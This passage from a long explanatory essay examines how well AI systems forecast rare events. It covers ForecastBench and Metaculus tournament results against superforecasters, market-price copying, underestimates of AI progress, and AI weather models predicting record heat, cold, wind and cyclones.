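Alexander then uses the size of past advances to estimate how good AI might become at forecasting. The scale puts the average person at 0, professional superforecasters at 35 and a perfect forecaster at about 100. The last column shows the average probability the AI would give to an event that will happen, if a prediction market gives it 50%.

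| If AI's lead over top humans were as large as... | AI's score | AI's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| the lead of prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| the lead of Samotsvety, an elite team, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| the lead of chess programs over human champions | 85 | 62% |

If the AI were well calibrated, its Brier score on such questions would be about 0.23 at the low end and 0.19 at the high end, compared with the market's 0.25. Those would be useful gains, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the smallest counts as "meaningfully" better. Narayanan and Kapoor did not set a threshold, and they were unsure how much to allow for minor human faults such as poor calibration.

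The analogies are loose, as Alexander admits, and some conversions between scales are rough guesses made with AI help. Chess is an especially doubtful guide because both players can see the whole board and luck plays no part in how the pieces move. A player can therefore keep improving in a way that a forecaster facing irreducible uncertainty cannot. Still, nobody has measured how accurate geopolitical forecasting can become, so it is equally conjectural to claim that humans are close to that limit or far below it.

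### Rare events and unpredictable events

Little in this argument so far concerns rarity, since births and poor grades are both common. Eclipses are easy to predict even though they are rare in any one town, whereas nobody can reliably predict something as common as a coin toss. Rarity makes prediction harder mainly by leaving few cases to learn from. Coups are hard to predict both because they are rare and because plotters keep secrets, crowds imitate each other and governments react.

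Measured by the Brier score, a rare event is less uncertain than a coin toss. If the best available information gives an event a probability of q, the lowest expected score anyone can achieve is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.0099 for an event with a 1% chance. However, nobody can say which of the 1% events will happen.

If an event had a 1% chance, given everything the forecaster could have known, a forecast of 1% was correct even if the event happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 1,000 such events, all independent. About ten should happen, and each may look like a failed forecast. But if none happened, that would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too high.

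R² can make good forecasts of uncommon events look like failures too. The well-calibrated analyst in the example of 100 countries and five coups would have an R² of only 0.12. A low R² for eviction is therefore weaker evidence of bad forecasting than a low R² for grades. Salganik and colleagues also found that errors for eviction, layoffs and job training were large for the families who experienced these events and small for the rest. The arithmetic of squared error would produce that pattern anyway. If a model gives every family a 5% chance of eviction, its squared error is 0.9025 for a family that is evicted and 0.0025 for one that is not.

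### Many good pictures, one outcome

Irreducible uncertainty is much less of a problem for image generators because they can fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. A generator asked to reproduce the exact photograph that a particular person will take tomorrow would face the same obstacles as a forecaster.

In the music experiment, a program that had to make up a plausible chart of the 48 songs could have succeeded by producing something like the result in any of the eight worlds, whereas a forecaster would have had to match one particular world. Real forecasts are judged against the one history that happens, even when another could easily have happened. A language model can write a convincing story about a coup in Chad in 2027, complete with names and dates, but it would almost certainly be wrong as a forecast.

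This asymmetry helps explain why pictures are easier to get right, but not why they improved so quickly, because a prompt allowed just as many good answers when generated pictures were crude. Similarly, a limit on how well events can be predicted can only explain why forecasters have stopped improving if they are already close to that limit.

Forecasters who give probabilities don't have to choose a single future, but they still have to weight each possibility correctly. A forecaster that considers only the most likely outcome will give every coup a probability of zero, whereas an image generator that always draws brown horses will still satisfy most people who ask for a horse.

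## The view that prediction has not stalled

Supporters of the fifth view deny that AI has been slow to get better at prediction, which the first four explanations mostly accept. Results from two public tournaments support the fifth view. The best AI systems trailed the best human forecasters in 2024 and 2025 but roughly matched them by the summer of 2026. In 2023 Narayanan remarked that AI's ability to predict the future was not improving. He was talking about job candidates and arrests, but the remark would now be wrong about ordinary questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter. The tournaments are much weaker evidence about AI's ability to predict coups and pandemics.

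### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are general-purpose language models inside a scaffold. Astral Codex Ten describes a scaffold as a program that leads the model through a long research process, supplying prompts, tools and advice on when to create subagents. The Forecasting Research Institute has outlined the system from Cassi AI, which led its tournament in July 2026. Given the question about a coup in Chad, such a system would work roughly like this:

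1. A model breaks the question into sub-questions, such as how often coups happen in the region and whether the president has recently dismissed any generals.
2. It writes search queries and retrieves up-to-date news and data.
3. It discards material that is irrelevant or out of date.
4. Several models each give a probability.
5. Another model examines their reasoning and settles on a final probability.

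Simpler versions also work. The forecasting site Metaculus runs bots that search the internet, put the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, forecast five times and combine the answers. Following the prompt, the model writes down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "no" and "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most questions, but it always pushes the forecast for a coup towards "no".

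A team's accuracy also depends on how it combines its forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median. If five bots put the chance of a coup at 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 30%, the team's forecast is 4%. This limits the effect of one bot's wild guess, but the team's forecast would still be 4% even if the bot that forecast 30% had found real evidence of a plot.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can look up a base rate for almost every part of a forecast. For one question, a system from the company Preseen worked through Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models still could not compete with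 the best people. De Neufville still sees flaws, including overconfidence, mistakes with probability and trouble reading some web pages.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which sets 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, such as whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its average over the past year. Software writes these by filling in templates from regularly updated sources. The other half are market questions from prediction sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Forecasters join at different times and so answer different questions. To compare them, the organisers adjust each Brier score for difficulty, so that they penalise a poor forecast less on a hard question.

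*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 in 2025, where lower is better. The best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, released about two years earlier, scored 0.131. Over the previous year, the public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. By extending the trend in AI scores in a straight line, Bastani and colleagues estimated that AI would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

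AI reached that point a few months before the central estimate. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the other companies' systems, the figure was between 14% and 16%. The test therefore found no clear difference, but it did not establish that the systems were as accurate as superforecasters.

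Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers these the better test of human-like skill, because many of them call for judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions favour a machine that can look up a lot of data. However, it described the result as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

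Metaculus runs a separate series called FutureEval, in which a team of the ten best bots faces a team of ten professional forecasters. To choose the bots, Metaculus ranks them on other questions from the same season. If an event happens, the bots' score against the professionals is:

100 × ln(b / p)

b is the probability the bots assigned to the event, and p is the probability the professionals assigned to it. If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses their probabilities of "no" instead. A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each season's average into a single imaginary question on which the professionals gave the correct answer 50%.

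| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically clear human win? | Bots' probability if professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 49.9% |

The bots showed no clear improvement in the first year, so an observer in mid-2025 could reasonably have said that AI forecasting had stalled. They improved between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The 95% ranges for the two scores do not overlap (−28.63 to −11.41 for the earlier, −4.87 to 2.37 for the later), so luck is an unlikely explanation. Wilson (2026) points out in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the further change in the summer is far too small to mean anything.

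Better general-purpose models seem to account for much of the gain. In the spring, the ten highest-ranked outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. Metaculus also ran two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned more before answering scored higher in all eight cases. Seven of the top ten bots came from hobbyists. This complicates the feedback view, since hobbyists could hardly have trained a large model on hundreds of thousands of resolved questions. Skills that models had learned on other tasks apparently carried over to forecasting, a possibility Karpathy had allowed for.

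Better scaffolds also contributed. Metaculus's best simple bot came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in the spring of 2026, even though it ran on a newer model by then. Adding bots to a team did not help beyond a certain point. A team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08 against the professionals.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which they compete with the site's human users. Preseen's system finished third in the spring of 2026. In late August, according to de Neufville, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, and one named laertes was in the lead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

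De Neufville likens these placings to exhibition results, and beating most entrants is easier than it sounds. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that one simple bot ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against only the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

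### Is the comparison with humans fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute keeps comparing newer AI systems with human forecasts it collected in July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and did little updating, although discussion and updating are normally essential to their forecasting.

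These complaints about ForecastBench are fair. The institute says its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. But FutureEval recruits professionals every season, and the gap nearly closed there too. In the spring the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had 90 minutes. Good Judgment's July post cited Metaculus's professionals as evidence that people were still well ahead. By September Metaculus had published its spring results in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). But FutureEval doesn't settle the point about updating, because three days leave little time for the news to change.

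Another objection is that market questions may reward copying. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the organisers give entrants the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the price itself. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 423,396 forecasts on market questions to see how much entrants added. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

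This comparison uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as using the price that entrants saw. The later price reflects ten more days of news, and the entrants do slightly better against the earlier one. That second comparison uses the Brier Index, which converts the Brier score to a scale on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50.

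| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models barely beat a forecaster who always predicts 50% when they were not given the market price, and did worse than simply copying the price when they were. This is a serious reason for caution about most of the leaderboard, but it does not explain the best result. Cassi's system scored well above what copying the market price would have achieved, and the superforecasters had also seen the market prices. The system's lead over them is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either score.

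A forecast copied from market prices can't be more accurate than the market, so it will be wrong when the market is. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better on the September 2025 decision, holding their forecast of an interest-rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. However, one correct forecast of 100% is poor evidence of judgment, because a forecaster who gives the unlikely outcome no chance will look slightly better than a cautious one until that outcome happens.

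The best individual professionals also remain ahead of the bots. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together in the summer of 2026, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, because the more individuals a ranking includes, the more likely it is that luck puts one of them in the wrong place. Even so, a client hiring a single forecaster would have some reason to choose a person, if the client knew which person to hire.

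### How much the tournaments show about rare events

Neither organiser's report of these results gives a separate score for unlikely events. Metaculus breaks its spring scores down by question type but not by probability. The bots did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions and slightly better on numerical ones. About 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the whole tournament had the answer "no", so the typical question was not about a rare event.

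Only 63 of the questions that both teams answered in the spring were yes-or-no questions. Even if all 63 had been about events with a 5% chance, only about three of those events would have happened. By the earlier calculation, about 16 would have to happen to show that a forecaster was giving such events twice their true probability.

FutureEval's logarithmic score does penalize overconfidence about rare events heavily, but with so few questions, this makes the result depend on luck. When the professionals give an event a 5% chance and the bots give it 1%, the bots gain 4 points if it doesn't happen and lose 161 if it does. One such loss in the spring tournament, which had 99 questions, would lower the bots' average by 1.6 points, more than the professionals' lead that season. Ten such questions where the event didn't happen would raise the average by 0.4 points, more than the lead in the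 summer.

ForecastBench has many more unlikely events. Dominus found that half of its market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%. Some of these events almost certainly won't happen and others almost certainly will, but in both cases the forecaster has to judge the chance of a surprise. The organisers average the scores on these questions with the scores on all the others. They use the Brier score, which hardly distinguishes a 1% risk from a 2% one.

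There is much less data on the human forecasters. Only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have resolved. If half of those were nearly certain, that would be about 28 questions, and Dominus reports that the superforecasters' set had a smaller share of nearly certain questions than the full pool. With at most a 5% chance of a surprise on each, the expected number of surprises would be below two. Parity between AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench is therefore almost no evidence of which is better at judging small risks.

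A comparison between AI and the market would be more informative, because the pool contains roughly 3,000 resolved market questions. If about 1,500 are nearly certain and the average chance of a surprise is 2%, about 30 should end in surprises, enough to reveal a large bias. Dominus sorted the forecasts by price and found that the average entrant did worst, relative to the market, on the nearly certain questions. The difference in Brier score between these and the most uncertain questions was 0.035, or 0.013 for the 90 strongest entries. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since nobody can improve much on a market price of 2% when it is accurate. But the gap is still a reason to doubt that skill on uncertain questions carries over to questions about unlikely events.

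The subject matter is another limitation. Good Judgment complains that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are nothing like the emerging risks and sparse-data problems its clients ask about. Clients may also want to know what would follow an unusual event, such as whether a president's death would lead to a coup. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected AI to improve at them gradually and thought it still trailed top superforecasters.

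### A million forecasts from prediction platforms

A study published in PNAS in October 2026 gives a better idea of how reliable the markets are. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Study from Tel Aviv University*, reports that Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering 12 subjects over a decade. These were the collective forecasts of each platform's users, so the study is evidence about crowds and not directly about AI.

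On average the crowds were very well calibrated. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint on the same kind of data, adds that calibration appears early, when little information is available, and holds across platforms and subjects despite some biases. Matching the market on ordinary questions is therefore a real achievement for an AI system.

The crowds overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. These opposite errors can cancel out in an average, so a platform could be well calibrated overall and still exaggerate the risk of war. An AI forecaster that stays close to market prices will exaggerate it too.

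EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) stresses that calibration describes groups of forecasts and does not make any single forecast certain. Good calibration also does not show that the crowds could tell risky cases from safe ones.

Prices for rare events can also swing widely. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket prices implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic that year. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reported that the chance was down to 5% once the initial shock had passed. If no pandemic is declared that year, the 5% price will score better, but that alone can't show that 19% was an overreaction to what people knew in May.

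A dataset of this size lets researchers check forecasts of small risks as a group. If only one forecast in a hundred were close to 1%, there would be about 10,000 such forecasts, and about 100 of the predicted events would happen if the forecasts were accurate. Forecasts in related markets are often right or wrong together, so the evidence would be weaker than those numbers suggest, but it would far exceed what any forecasting tournament has produced.

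### The hard case of AI progress

Forecasters have had particular trouble predicting AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI announced a solution to one in September. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

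One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. The outcome does count against the forecast, since the solution would have been ten times as likely if the true chance had been 50%. But people single out this forecast because it failed. Someone who correctly gives 5% to each of 20 unrelated events has a 64% chance of seeing at least one happen, and a critic could then present that one as a blunder.

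Todd provides a longer list. Todd's own forecasts in the table were more optimistic than most.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
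| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

All six forecasts were too slow. The chance of that would be one in 64 if the forecasts were independent and equally likely to err in either direction, but they are not independent, because a single mistake about the general pace of AI would skew them all. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and that many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. Most forecasters did correctly expect no large effect on employment or GDP by now, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

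Most of the list concerns quantities rather than rare events, but an error of this kind distorts forecasts of unlikely outcomes the most. Suppose forecasters expect some measure of progress to follow a bell curve, and they centre the curve one standard deviation too low. If they give progress a 50% chance of exceeding some level, the true chance is 84%. If they give it a 5% chance of exceeding a higher level, the true chance is 26%, and if they give it a 1% chance, the true chance is 9%. Their estimate is too low by a factor of nine for the least likely outcome and by a factor of less than two for the 50% one.

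AI forecasters have caught up with the best humans, but they made the same mistake and were among those who gave a Millennium Problem a 5% chance of being solved. The record of past forecasts would not have helped much. Gilead and colleagues found that crowds usually overestimate the chances of events in technology, so a forecaster who lowered every technology forecast to correct for that would have underestimated AI even more.

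## Can AI forecast weather more extreme than its training data?

Unlike coup forecasters, weather forecasters have an enormous archive, can check each forecast within days, and can rely on well-tested laws of physics that limit what can happen next. They still lack examples of unprecedented extremes, which makes weather a good test of the data view. A record-breaking heatwave is hotter than anything in the archive for that place and time of year. A model that can only reproduce its training data should therefore forecast ordinary weather well but record-breaking weather badly.

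Researchers seemed to have found this in April 2026. By October, two other groups had reported that newer AI models beat a leading physics-based system at forecasting record heat. Together, the studies suggest that AI can often forecast weather that is new to a particular place, but they give little reason to think it can forecast a storm stronger than any similar storm in its training data.

### Two ways to compute the weather

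A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes, starts from an estimate of current conditions, and repeatedly solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. The same equations apply when the temperature passes an old record. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the two physics-based systems that researchers usually compare with AI. One, HRES, is deterministic, meaning it produces a single forecast. The other is an ensemble of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. If 10 of the 50 show a heatwave, the implied probability is 20%.

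A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Most such models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based model. Four snapshots a day from 1979 to 2017 add up to about 57,000, each covering more than a million points on the globe. In a typical design, the network takes one snapshot and predicts the weather six hours later, and training adjusts the network to reduce its error. To forecast further ahead, the network uses its own output as the next input.

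Many early models learned by minimising squared error, which makes them predict an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm has an even chance of hitting a town with winds of 40 metres per second or missing it and leaving winds of 10. A forecast of 25 has an expected squared error of 225, while a forecast of 40 has one of 450. The model therefore learns to predict 25, which is wrong in both cases and understates the danger if the storm hits. The further ahead it forecasts, the more possible futures it averages over and the lower its predicted peaks become.

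Newer AI models avoid this by producing ensembles. Google DeepMind's GenCast uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators, to turn random noise into a possible future state of the atmosphere. A forecaster can generate 50 such futures and count how many include a heatwave. Google's WeatherNext 2, also known as FGN, produces ensembles without diffusion. Its developers trained it on CRPS, the score that evaluates the whole forecast distribution.

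### Removing the strongest storms

The most direct test of the data view is to remove the extremes from the archive and train the model again. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a deterministic model that takes relatively little computing power to train. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed every snapshot in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This took out roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. The removed snapshots made up a quarter of the archive, so the researchers also trained a control version on an archive of the same reduced size, from which they had removed other snapshots but not the strong cyclones.

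They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, in which pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. The control version did about as well as one trained on the full archive. The version trained without strong cyclones produced forecasts that barely went below 980 hectopascals, which would have led emergency planners relying on it to prepare for a moderate storm. When it started from a cyclone already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the cyclone would weaken.

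The same version predicted the paths of these cyclones about as well as the version trained on all the data. Large-scale winds steer cyclones, and those winds are not rare. Its global weather scores were also similar, so a developer who checked only those averages would have missed the failure.

Sun and colleagues also found that training on strong cyclones in one ocean could help FourCastNet forecast those in another. Versions trained without strong western Pacific cyclones but with strong cyclones from elsewhere forecast many western Pacific cyclones below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 storms tested there, they did about as well as the versions trained on the full archive. Low pressure alone was not enough. The archive without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but those storms get their energy in a different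 way and did not help.

This is strong evidence that FourCastNet could not extrapolate from weaker cyclones to Category 5 ones. Sun and colleagues expected other AI models to have the same limit because they learn in a similar way, but did not repeat the experiment on the newer ensembles.

### Why forecasts of records look too low

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on real extremes. For every point on land outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then searched 2020 for cases that broke these records and found 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. About one in 1,100 possible cases was a heat record.

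The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on records at almost every lead time up to ten days, with the largest advantage at short range. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compared this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. They found the same pattern in 2018.

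But an error that grows with the margin is not good evidence of a cap. Suppose the best possible forecast for a day is a bell curve centred on 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the old record is 40 °C. On days hotter than 40 °C, the average temperature will be about 41.1 °C, so a model that correctly predicted the average of 38 °C will look 3.1 °C too low. On days hotter than 42 °C, it will look 4.7 °C too low. This effect comes from choosing the cases by their outcome, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove it in general in *Beyond the record*.

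This effect is weaker in HRES because it forecasts one possible future rather than an average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that on record-hot days, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's own ensemble more than 80% of the time. HRES and the ensemble use the same kind of physics, so averaging alone can make forecasts of records look too low.

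Zhang and colleagues knew about the selection problem, so they also compared the models on cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check on a coarser grid, which model did better on heat depended on the dataset they treated as correct.

A forecast that is too low can still contain useful information. If temperatures above 40 °C regularly follow a model's forecasts of 37 °C, a forecaster can learn to read 37 °C as a warning. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used past results in this way to convert each model's single forecasts into probabilities, requiring only that a higher forecast imply higher temperatures. After the conversion, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than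 HRES in most settings, including at thresholds that matched historical records. The researchers fitted and tested the conversion on the same data from 2020, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contained, not how well a forecaster could have used it at the time.

### A score that counts misses and false alarms

One way round the selection problem is the threshold-weighted CRPS, the kind of weighted score that Lerch and colleagues favour. For record heat, it adds up the forecast's errors only at temperatures above the old record, r, but still counts every day:

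Score = ∫ᵣ^∞ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

As in the ordinary CRPS, F describes the forecast, y is the temperature that occurs, and lower scores are better.

Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate the score with an old record of 40 °C and a forecast that follows a bell curve centred on 41 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. This forecast gives an 84% chance of a new record. They first raise every temperature below 40 °C to 40 °C, in both the forecast and the outcome, which moves the other 16% of the forecast's probability to 40 °C. They then calculate the ordinary CRPS from the adjusted values.

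If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the score is 1.45, because the forecast gave too little probability to heat that extreme. If it reaches 38 °C, the outcome counts as 40 °C and the score is 0.60, because the forecast gave some probability to a record that did not occur. The table adds a cautious forecast and an alarmist one with the same spread.

| Centre of the forecast | Score if it reaches 43 °C | Score if it reaches 38 °C |
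|---|---|---|
| 38 °C | 2.98 | less than 0.001 |
| 41 °C | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| 44 °C | 0.60 | 3.44 |

If forecasts were scored only on record days, the alarmist would look best, like the extremist in Lerch and colleagues' simulation. The last column shows how much each false alarm worsens the alarmist's score. On average, forecasters get the best score by giving the probabilities they believe.

The score ignores differences between temperatures below the record. On a day that reaches 38 °C, forecasts of 20 °C and 39 °C can score equally well, so testers also need the ordinary CRPS.

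### AI ensembles on record heat, cold and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues used this score to compare four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble over land in 2022. The four were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They took their records from ERA5 for 1979 to 2021. To test more extreme outcomes, they raised the threshold by multiples of the standard deviation of each place's yearly extremes for that month. The table shows how much lower the AI ensembles' scores were than the physics ensemble's, from the smallest reduction to the largest.

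| Extreme | Days ahead | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2 | 18.0 to 34.4% | 55.1 to 61.7% |
| Heat | 10 | 1.9 to 10.1% | 26.0 to 45.8% |
| Cold | 2 | 33.7 to 40.6% | 20.0 to 41.5% |

For heat, the AI models' advantage grew as the threshold rose, whereas it should have shrunk if their forecasts had a cap near the old record. However, only 28 cases of heat passed the highest threshold in the table, and some of those were probably neighbouring points in the same heatwave. The physics ensemble also predicted such extreme heat about eight times too often, so the AI models gained a lot by raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases where the heat occurred, WeatherNext 2's full forecast distribution was 17.9% worse than the physics ensemble's by ordinary CRPS.

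The cold results are better evidence that AI can forecast beyond the old record, because WeatherNext 2's advantage came from the extreme cases. In the 203 cases that passed the same threshold for cold, its average threshold-weighted score two days ahead was 0.38, compared with 0.74 for the physics ensemble.

Wind was harder for the AI ensembles. Two days ahead, three of them improved on the physics ensemble by 16 to 19% at the old record, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were both about 5% worse than the physics ensemble. ArchesWeatherGen was the only AI ensemble that stayed ahead of the physics ensemble throughout.

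Wessel and colleagues studied heat in the same year on a finer grid, with forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, GenCast's live forecasting version. They also tested a version of the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, because weather services rarely publish raw output.

| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
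|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9 to 17% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11 to 21% |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9 to 16% |
| Physics ensemble, raw | baseline | 39 to 45% |

The corrected physics ensemble missed as few records as the AI models, but partly by predicting too many. Only 0.72 records occurred for every one it forecast. For WeatherNext 2 the figure was about 0.97, which is close to perfect calibration on average. The raw physics ensemble predicted too few, with 1.48 records occurring for every one it forecast.

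During a heatwave on 19 July 2022, London's temperature was higher than in all 50 of the physics-based forecasts made 12 and 36 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. In Brussels, though, the AI models at first predicted too much heat.

At least for temperature, these results contradict the prediction by Zhang and colleagues that AI ensembles would probably have the same trouble with records. Both replies cover only one year. Wessel and colleagues also warn that success with heat may not carry over to cyclones or extreme rain, because temperature varies smoothly from place to place.

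### Which dataset counts as the truth

Thermometers don't cover the whole planet, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather, such as ERA5 or the HRES analysis. The HRES analysis is ECMWF's estimate of conditions when an HRES forecast begins. ERA5 has a resolution of about 31 kilometres and the HRES analysis about 9, so they can differ a lot in mountains and along coasts. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

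In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues judged the AI models against ERA5 and judged HRES against its own analysis, as is common practice. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid and judged every model against both ERA5 and the HRES analysis. The table gives the typical error, in °C, of two-day forecasts of the heat records in ERA5.

| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the HRES analysis |
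|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

The forecasts and cases are the same in both columns, yet HRES moves from last place to first. The heat result therefore reflects the choice of which dataset to treat as the truth at least as much as the models' ability to extrapolate. For wind, HRES had the smallest error on observed records whichever dataset was used, so that part of the original finding is better supported.

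The favourable results for AI also depend on this choice. Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts against the HRES analysis, on which developers had fine-tuned both AI models. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had a better Brier score than the AI models for heat records three days ahead, but a worse one at three and a half days. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all against the HRES analysis.

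The fairest check used readings from 5,778 weather stations, because none of the AI models had trained directly on them. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. Both AI ensembles still missed about half of the records completely, but the physics ensemble missed 62 to 63%. The AI advantage on record heat is therefore probably real, but smaller than the main figures suggest.

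### New to Dubai but not to the archive

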